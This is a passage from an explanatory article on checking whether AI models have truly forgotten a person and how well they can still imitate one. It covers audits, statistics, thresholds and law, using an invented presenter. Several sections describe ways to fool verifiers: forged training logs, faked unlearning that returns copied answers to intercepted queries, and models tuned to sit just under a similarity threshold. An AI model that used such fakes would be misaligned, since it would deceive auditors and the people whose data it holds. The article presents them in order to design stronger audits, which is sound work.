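Thudi and colleagues showed that a company could falsify its training log, which lists the batches and the weights after each step. A checker can repeat a step to see whether it leads to the recorded weights, but a different batch can lead to nearly the same weights. The researchers took a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and searched at random for batches that could replace those containing a certain image. With large batches, the resulting weights differed from the recorded ones by only about 0.000001. A company already has the true log, so it needs to forge only the steps that used Varga's data.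 Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can prove unlearning only by showing that it ran a suitable procedure under outside scrutiny.

### Replies from training logs and cryptography

Whether a forged log would succeed depends on how much error the checker allows. Computers don't repeat a training step exactly, because they may add the same numbers in a different order. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured this ordinary error and compared it with the error from forging.

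A well-informed checker would catch a forgery that replaced every example in a batch. The forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest ordinary error at two common levels of numerical precision, and about 100 times the largest ordinary error at a third, coarser level.

Replacing one example in a large batch is harder to detect, which is the likely case for a person with little data. The error ranged from close to the ordinary level to nearly 100,000 times that level, depending on the example and the stage of training. The company would have to forge every step that used the example, so one substitute with a high error could expose the forgery.

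The checker also has to choose an error limit. For the digit-reading network, repeating a step on the same kind of graphics processor gave an error of about 0.00000001, but on a different kind the error could reach 0.000001. If the limit were based on the smaller figure, the checker would reject an honest company that had used different hardware. With a limit based on the larger figure, the checker might accept a forgery, because Thudi and colleagues achieved an error of about that size by forging.

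*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to think forgeries are detectable. It shows that, under certain assumptions, the set of data points that could imitate a given training step to within an error *ε* shrinks in proportion to *ε*^((*d*−*r*)/2). Here *d* is the number of values in a data point, and *r* is a smaller number that depends on the model. If *d* − *r* is 20 and *ε* is 0.01, the factor is 0.01^10, or 10^−20. Ordinary data would almost never contain a suitable substitute, so a forger would have to construct one, and it might look odd to anyone who examined the batch.

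These replies show that a complete log is much better evidence than Thudi and colleagues suggested, but they don't show that checking the weights alone is enough. They also haven't been tested under realistic conditions. Suliman and colleagues experimented only on models with fewer than 6 million weights, and few companies would give a columnist's expert their full training data.

Cryptography could remove the need to hand over the data. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a system in which the company retrains the model without the person's data and proves that it carried out each step correctly. The system is designed to resist forged batches. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) lists three things a company could prove this way: that it trained the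 original model as stated, that it carried out the removal, and that a particular item is no longer in the dataset.

*ZK-APEX* (2025), however, argues that existing proofs of full retraining take too much computation to be practical, and that a company could still choose to keep examples that have nearly the same effect as the ones it removed. Even a perfect proof would cover only the items listed in it. A proof that Varga's file is missing from the dataset wouldn't rule out an edited copy, and she would still need evidence that the chatbot she uses runs the model covered by the proof.

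### Checking behaviour against a retrained model

The claim that a model behaves like a retrained one has a precise definition, which Sarwar and colleagues also give in their survey:

Pr[*U* ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* · Pr[*R* ∈ *S*] + *δ*

*U* is the unlearned model, *R* is a retrained one, and *S* is any set of possible results. The same must hold with *U* and *R* swapped. Small values of *ε* and *δ* mean that no test can reliably tell the two apart. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0, for example, a test that flags 10% of retrained models can flag at most about 11% of unlearned ones.

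*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) presents a way to show that a method doesn't meet this guarantee. The auditor randomly chooses half of a set of batches, trains a model on them along with the rest of the data, and then uses the method to remove them. The auditor then guesses from the finished model which batches had been in the training data. If the removal were perfect, the guesses would be right about half the time. A higher success rate sets a minimum for *ε*.

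Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested the audit on images and on text by Shakespeare. For methods with a mathematical guarantee, the audit found only very small minimums for *ε*. For common methods without one, such as further training on the retained data, the minimum often exceeded 50 or 60. Since e^50 is about 5 × 10^21, an *ε* that large gives practically no guarantee. A small minimum doesn't prove that the true *ε* is small, because a better audit might find a larger minimum. The tests also involved running training and removal many times, which a company would have to permit and someone would have to pay for.

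A checker who can only query the finished model is easier to deceive. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) showed this in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* with image classifiers, including one that recognizes faces. They faked the removal of a whole category, such as one person's face, by retraining only the classifier's last layer to give uncertain answers. They faked the removal of single images by intercepting queries about those images and returning answers copied from similar images outside the training data. Checks based on outputs accepted about 97% of the fakes.

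They then compared the internal representations of the original and the supposedly unlearned model. A genuine removal should change how the model represents the removed images more than how it represents comparable retained images. This check rejected more than 99% of the fakes, but it requires access to the internals of both models and an assurance that the company hasn't tampered with what the checker sees. Passing it also shows only that something changed, not necessarily that the information is gone.

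*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods on two benchmarks. None combined good forgetting, good performance on other material, resistance to membership tests and evidence that a user could verify. The paper proposes training an extra signal into the model after the removal. An auditor with internal access can detect this signal, but it is hidden from ordinary users. Detecting it could confirm that the company processed a request, but it is weaker evidence that the person's information has left the weights, because the company adds the signal separately.

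### What three hundred failed attempts establish

Varga may care less about how the company changed the model than about whether it can still imitate her. A checker can try to produce an imitation *n* times and count the successes. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

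(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 attempts produce no recognizable imitation, the checker can say with 95% confidence that the model produces one in less than about 1% of attempts. Even a rate below 1% could still be a problem, because someone who generates a hundred outputs needs only one good imitation. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the checker would need about 30,000 attempts with no recognizable imitation.

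The attempts also have to be independent. If the checker generates 30 texts from each of ten prompts, and a prompt either works nearly every time or never, the test is closer to ten attempts than to 300. The exact bound for ten attempts is 26%. Missed imitations also raise the bound. If the scorer recognizes only 80% of real imitations, a 1% bound becomes 1.25%.

The main limitation is that the bound applies only to the kind of prompts the checker sampled, however many of them the checker tries. A bound based on three hundred requests for "a column by Ilse Varga" does not cover requests that include three of her columns, describe her without naming her, or use another language. A determined user will try different routes until one works, and the edited image generator that resisted every text-based attack still reproduced faces when the testers bypassed the text. A useful report would therefore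 give a separate bound for each route and say how the checker chose the prompts.

### Privacy guarantees for a whole person

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that covers every possible test, including future ones. It uses the same inequality as above, but compares a model trained with certain data to one trained without it, before any removal. For person-level privacy, that data is everything the person contributed, so the added noise has to hide all of it, not just one item. If *ε* is small, the model behaves almost as if Varga's data had never been in the training set, and the company has little left to remove.

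A guarantee for single items is much weaker. If each of Varga's columns has *ε* = 0.01 and the model trained on 500 of them, the guarantee for all her columns together could be as weak as *ε* = 5, which allows some results to be about 148 times as likely with her columns as without them. The company must also know which items are hers. A guarantee that covers her columns doesn't cover a colleague's profile of her or a website that quotes her at length. The promise also depends on how the company trained the model, so she would again need an audit or a proof to know that the company had kept it.

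The guarantee only limits the difference her data makes, and a model that never trained on her may already be able to clone her voice from a reference sample. Even a perfect guarantee therefore wouldn't prevent imitation. Suppose 90% of the clones from such a model pass as her. The inequality works in both directions, so with *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0, at least 81% of the clones from a model that did train on her must pass too.

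## Where to set the threshold

A company that wants to limit imitation has to choose the similarity score above which a model counts as too similar to the person. The right cut-off depends on what the company will do with the result and on who is harmed when the result is wrong.

### Four thresholds and the decisions they serve

People use the word "threshold" for four different quantities.

| Threshold on | What it measures | Decision it could serve | What it can miss |
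|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The person's images, words or minutes of speech in the training data | Which data to filter out before training | Imitation from a reference sample |
| Similarity | Closeness of one output to the real person | Whether to block that output | Likeness the recognizer ignores, such as speech rhythm |
| Pass rate | Share of outputs that reach the similarity threshold | Whether to release a model, or whether a removed person is still easy to imitate | One excellent imitation among many failures |
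| Extraction | Chance of getting the person's data out of the model | Whether a removal request for facts or text has succeeded | New output that resembles the person |

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, if a speech model never trained on Ilse Varga, the invented presenter, her exposure is zero, but most of the model's clones of her voice might still pass.

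Verma and colleagues offer their imitation threshold as a guide for developers, who could, for example, limit each person to 200 training images. This cap would probably make recognizable likenesses rarer in a generator that works from names. But the developer would have to identify the people in billions of photographs, and running face recognition on everyone conflicts with the aim of protecting their privacy.

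A limit on the pass rate doesn't limit the number of imitations. If users asked for Varga's voice a million times, a pass rate of 0.1% would still give them about 1,000 recognizable clips.

Repeated attempts make extraction more likely too. Cooper and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.1% per attempt for memorized passages. At that rate, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of extracting the passage at least once. To keep the chance over 1,000 attempts below 1%, a regulator would have to set the limit at about 1 in 100,000 per attempt.

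### What a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 means

If a recognizer has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a generated face will match about 100 of every million unrelated people, or about 600 in a country of six million. A picture that matches Varga may therefore match hundreds of other people, and the score can't show which of them the user wanted to imitate. The tester has to determine that from the prompt, the uploaded photograph or the caption.

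A service that blocks imitations must also compare each upload with everyone on its protected list, and each comparison adds a chance of a false match. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 0.01% false match rate, an innocent upload has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999^1000) of at least one false match against a list of 1,000 people. With 10,000 people, the chance is 63%, and the service would need a false match rate of about one in a million to bring it down to 1%. This may have contributed to the failure of the filter that Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried, since a single score above 0.86 against any recording of any forgotten speaker triggered it.

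Small studies can't verify a false-match rate as low as 1 in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester needs about 30,000 independent pairs without a false match to show that the rate is below that level. Fifty speakers form only 1,225 pairs. About 250 speakers would form enough, but the tester would need more speakers than that because pairs that share a speaker aren't independent.

The rate also varies between demographic groups. In a 2019 study, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many face recognizers had false match rates 10 to 100 times as high for some groups as for others. A threshold with an average rate of 1 in 10,000 could therefore produce 1,000 lookalikes per million for women of Varga's background.

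### Weighing a missed imitation against a blocked lookalike

The best threshold depends on how serious missed imitations and false alarms are, and on how often people attempt harmful and legitimate uses. If a voice-cloning service misses an imitation, a fraudster may take a family's savings, but if it blocks a customer because she sounds like someone else, she may be unable to use a clone of her own voice.

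In this invented example, the service receives 100,000 legitimate uploads and 50 attempts to imitate Varga. Blocking one legitimate upload does 1 unit of harm. The last three columns show the total harm under different assumptions about how much harm one missed imitation does.

| Similarity threshold | Legitimate uploads blocked | Imitations missed | Total if a miss costs 1 | Total if a miss costs 50 | Total if a miss costs 1,000 |
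|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 1,050 | **2,000** |
| 0.50 | 100 | 3 | 103 | **250** | 3,100 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 10 | **20** | 510 | 10,010 |

The best threshold (in bold) falls from 0.60 to 0.40 as the penalty for a missed imitation rises. It also falls if imitation attempts become more common. With 500 attempts and a penalty of 50 per miss, the totals would be 1,500 at 0.40, 1,600 at 0.50 and 5,010 at 0.60, so 0.40 would be slightly better than 0.50.

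The company that chooses the threshold loses customers when it blocks legitimate uploads, while Varga and her listeners suffer most of the harm from imitations. The company therefore has a reason to prefer a high threshold. A company testing whether it has removed a person from its own model has the same incentive, because a higher threshold makes fewer outputs count as imitations.

### Border gates and forensic reports

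Automated border gates compare a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport. Frontex, the EU's border agency, recommended in its 2015 guidelines that gates have a false match rate of 0.1% and reject no more than 5% of genuine travellers. A rejected traveller usually just has to see an officer, whereas a false match may let an impostor into the country.

For a filter, a false match blocks an innocent user and a missed match lets an imitation through. Lowering the false match rate makes a filter easier to get past, whereas it makes a border gate harder to fool. A company that copied the border threshold would be using a number chosen for a different balance of harms. The gate also makes only one comparison per traveller, while a filter compares each upload with every protected person. With 10,000 protected people and a false match rate of 0.1% per comparison, a filter would block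 nearly every upload.

Forensic experts who compare voices or texts often avoid giving a yes-or-no verdict. They report a likelihood ratio:

LR = *P*(evidence | same person) / *P*(evidence | different people)

Suppose a recognizer accepts 96% of real pairs of Varga's recordings and has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. If the only evidence is that a disputed recording matched, the likelihood ratio is 0.96/0.0001 = 9,600. Many European forensic laboratories use a verbal scale on which a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000 is "strong" support.

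Strong support doesn't by itself make it likely that the voice is Varga's. If any of a million women could have made the recording, we'd expect about 100 false matches and at most one true match, so the chance that she made it is only about 1%. If other evidence had narrowed the field to ten equally likely women, the same match would put that chance above 99.9%. The expert reports the ratio, and the court combines it with the other evidence.

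An expert can also calculate the ratio for the exact score, which is more informative than a pass or fail. To calibrate the ratio, the expert finds out how often such a score occurs in same-person and different-person pairs recorded under similar conditions. Text comparison needs similar calibration. LambdaG, the verifier that compares an author's grammatical habits with other people's, produces the logarithm of a ratio, but experts still have to calibrate it on texts like the disputed ones.

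The likelihood ratio also gives the best threshold for a filter. The service should block an upload when

LR > (legitimate uploads / imitation attempts) × (cost of a block / cost of a miss)

In the example above, there are 2,000 legitimate uploads for every attempt. If missing an attempt is 50 times as bad as blocking a legitimate upload, the service should block uploads with a ratio above 2,000/50 = 40. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the ratio has to exceed 2,000.

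For a clone, an expert would have to compare how likely the score is if the user gave the model Varga's voice with how likely it is if the user gave it another voice. The choice between "same person" and "different people" doesn't apply, because nobody spoke the words. Calibrating the ratio of the two likelihoods requires clones of many known people, preferably made with the same model.

### Legal tests

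The main federal proposal on imitation in the United States is the Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). It would give everyone, famous or not, the right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or appearance. It would cover only replicas that are "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as that person. Victims could sue anyone who knowingly published an unauthorized replica. They could also sue over products made mainly to replicate specifically identified people, or marketed for that purpose.

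The bill would exempt a general voice cloner, even if one of its users cloned Varga, but probably not a model fine-tuned to speak as her and offered to the public. It doesn't make training on her recordings unlawful. Its exclusions include satire, commentary and replicas whose use is "fleeting or negligible".

The bill comes closest to a technical matching standard in its definition of a digital fingerprint, a code that identifies one specific file with near certainty. The version introduced in May 2026 would have required sites that host users' uploads to match these codes and remove later copies of a reported replica. Sites could use a fingerprint to find a second copy of a fake clip of Varga, but not a new clip in the same cloned voice.

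The Judiciary Committee sent the bill to the full Senate in June. On 30 September 2026, Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a formal vote, although he had supported it in committee. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), Cruz worried that it could affect satirical sites such as The Onion and the AI-generated images that President Trump shares.

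Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a voice that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", including a simulation of it. The law covers people who knowingly publish an unauthorized imitation and tools whose primary purpose or function is to produce one. A general-purpose speech model would probably fall outside the provision on tools, though a court would have to decide what counts as its primary function.

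Denmark's proposal is not yet law. An earlier draft would have let people object to the publication of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), protection would last until 50 years after death, and platforms would remove unlawful imitations under existing EU rules. The draft exempted satire and social criticism, but the exemption didn't cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, according to *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk.

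The draft's planned start date of 1 July 2026 passed, and the government presented a new bill in October. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that culture minister Zenia Stampe hopes the bill can take effect at the turn of the year.

The EU's AI Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Anyone who uses an AI system to make one must disclose that it is artificial, though the duty is lighter for evidently artistic or satirical works. This duty, which under the Act's timetable has applied since August 2026, does not require Varga's consent.

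In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explained when a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous. Two risks must be "insignificant": that someone could extract the data of people in the training set from the model, and that queries could produce such data, even unintentionally. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. The Board says a model can't be anonymous if, for example, it was fine-tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice.

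In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors sued Lovo, a company they accused of selling clones of their voices under invented names. They discovered one of the clones when they heard a podcast in which a chatbot spoke with Paul Lehrman's voice. In July 2025, a federal court in New York let their claims under the state's civil rights and consumer protection laws proceed. It dismissed the claim that the clones infringed copyright by imitating the actors' voices, since US copyright in a recording doesn't cover new sounds that merely resemble it. It also dismissed the claim about training because the actors hadn't explained clearly enough how the training infringed their rights, but it allowed them to try again. The ruling did not decide whether Lovo was liable.

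| Rule | What it regulates | Whose recognition counts |
|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES bill | Outputs, and tools aimed at particular people | Unspecified |
| ELVIS Act | Outputs, and tools made mainly for unauthorized imitation | Unspecified |
| Danish draft | Published outputs | Unspecified |
| AI Act's deep fake rule | Labelling of outputs | "A person" who might think the content is authentic |
| Opinion 28/2024 | Trained models and the use of personal data to develop them | Nobody's, because the test is whether data can be obtained |
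| New York civil rights law, as applied in *Lovo* | Commercial use of outputs | People who know the person can be enough in picture cases |

The last entry is an older New York case, *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts* (1984). A company had advertised a skin product with a photograph of a woman and her young daughter bathing, seen from behind. Her husband recognized them. The state's highest court held that a jury could find them identifiable even though the photograph didn't show their faces, which a face recognizer would have needed to produce a score.

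### Where measurements fit the legal tests

None of these rules specifies a similarity score, a recognizer or an error rate. A score can support a claim that a voice is "readily identifiable", but a judge or jury has to decide whether it is.

Some of the rules require both resemblance and realism. Either property can occur without the other, as in a cartoon of Varga that is instantly recognizable but doesn't look authentic. Researchers measure the two separately, as Barrington and colleagues did in their experiments on voice clones. Evidence for a lawsuit under the NO FAKES bill would need both kinds of test on the same clips, since the clips that sound most like the person may not sound the most real.

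Opinion 28/2024 applies most directly to extraction tests. A model that recited someone's column or recalled their home address would be direct evidence that the model isn't anonymous. But the opinion's word "insignificant" doesn't specify how many attempts a tester should make or what success rate to accept. The opinion's test also concerns people whose data went into the model, so a clone made from an uploaded clip is little evidence of whether the model is anonymous. The upload may raise separate questions under privacy law.

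Writing style mostly falls outside these rules. The NO FAKES bill and the ELVIS Act protect voice and appearance, the Danish draft covers physical characteristics, and the AI Act's definition of a deep fake doesn't cover text. Copyright protects Varga's sentences but generally not her style. Even if an authorship verifier showed that a fake column closely resembled her work, she might have no claim unless the publisher had copied her sentences, used her name or defamed her.

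A random panel of the public couldn't recognize most private people even from real recordings, so a fair test for them would use relatives, colleagues or, in Varga's case, regular listeners. *Mimetic AI Systems* (Bukingolts, 2025) separates public figures, whose characteristics are widely known, from private figures, whose characteristics only people around them know but who remain easy to imitate from samples. Some older legal tests assume that the person imitated is a public figure. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the singer Bette Midler won the right to sue over a soundalike in a car advertisement, because her distinctive voice was widely known and the advertisers had deliberately imitated it.

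Bukingolts also describes imitation through a character. An audience may recognize a cloned cartoon voice as the character's without knowing the actor, so people asked in a survey who was speaking might all fail to name the actor, even if the clone matched the actor's voice perfectly. Comparing the clone with recordings of several actors would be a better test.

### For and against a fixed number

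A fixed threshold would let developers check whether a model complies before they release it. Auditors could repeat the test, and two people with equally close clones would get the same result. Verma and colleagues make a similar case for the exposure threshold, suggesting that copyright and privacy claims are less likely to be true for people below it. Using that threshold would give courts a simple rule, but it would wrongly reject claims from people whom a model can imitate from a few photographs.

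Lertpetchpun and colleagues object to relying on raw similarity scores because the scores depend heavily on the recognizer. A law that required similarity below 0.50 would be strict with one recognizer and meaningless with another. A law that named a particular recognizer would go out of date as soon as a better one appeared.

A fixed threshold is also easy to game. A developer could train a model until its imitations scored just under the threshold, and people might still recognize the person being imitated by features that the recognizer ignores. Testers could make this harder by keeping one recognizer secret, but then developers couldn't be sure in advance that their models would pass.

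Critics of the NO FAKES bill worry that it would block too much. Trendacosta (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms. This objection is to the law rather than to any score, but an automatic cut-off would make overblocking worse. A recognizer can't tell whether a clip is satire, and the closest likenesses may include parodies that the law is supposed to allow.

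Rules could instead set an error rate and let each tester find the score that achieves it, as the border guidelines do. For example, a regulator might require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, measured on people of similar age, sex and accent. This would largely solve the problem that different recognizers give different scores, and it would expose a threshold that works badly for one group. Setting a separate threshold for each group would even out the false match rates, but the tester would have to classify people by characteristics such as ethnicity, and two equally close imitations could get different verdicts. People would still have to decide borderline cases and exceptions such as satire.

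### What a test report should state

A report on one person should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and see which kinds of imitation the test leaves out. The table gives an example for Varga's voice, using invented figures.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can users imitate her voice from a ten-second recording? |
| Model | The version released on 1 November 2026, with its usual safeguards on |
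| Attempts | 300 clips, each from a different recording and a different sentence |
| Comparison material | Studio recordings of her that the model did not receive |
| Recognizer and threshold | Recognizer A at 0.50, which the developer did not use in training |
| Error rates | False matches: 1 in 10,000 for women with her accent; false non-matches: 4% for her real recordings |
| Pass rate | 24 of 300, or 8% (95% confidence interval: about 5% to 12%) |
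| Second recognizer | 21 of 300 passed at the same false match rate |
| Closest imitation | 0.71; the closest of 300 strangers' recordings scored 0.46 |
| Regular listeners | Most took 24 clips for her: 17 of the 24 that passed and 7 of the 276 that failed |
| Her data in training | 40 hours of broadcasts, according to the developer's records |
| Model trained without her | Not available, so the test can't measure the effect of her data |
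| Not tested | Prompts with her name alone, fine-tuning, other languages |

In this example, the recognizer and the listeners each accepted 24 of the 300 clips, but they disagreed about 14. If the legal question is whether people can readily identify her, the seven clips that only the listeners accepted may matter more than the seven that only the recognizer accepted. Reporting only the 8% pass rate would hide this disagreement.

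Given these entries, the company could truthfully say that most attempts with a ten-second recording failed, but not that the model is unable to imitate her, because 24 attempts passed and some of the easiest routes remain untested. For a removal request, the report should also include results from the same test on the model before the removal. A report about her face or writing would also need a check for copied photographs or sentences, and one about a named prompt should list the spellings and descriptions the tester tried.
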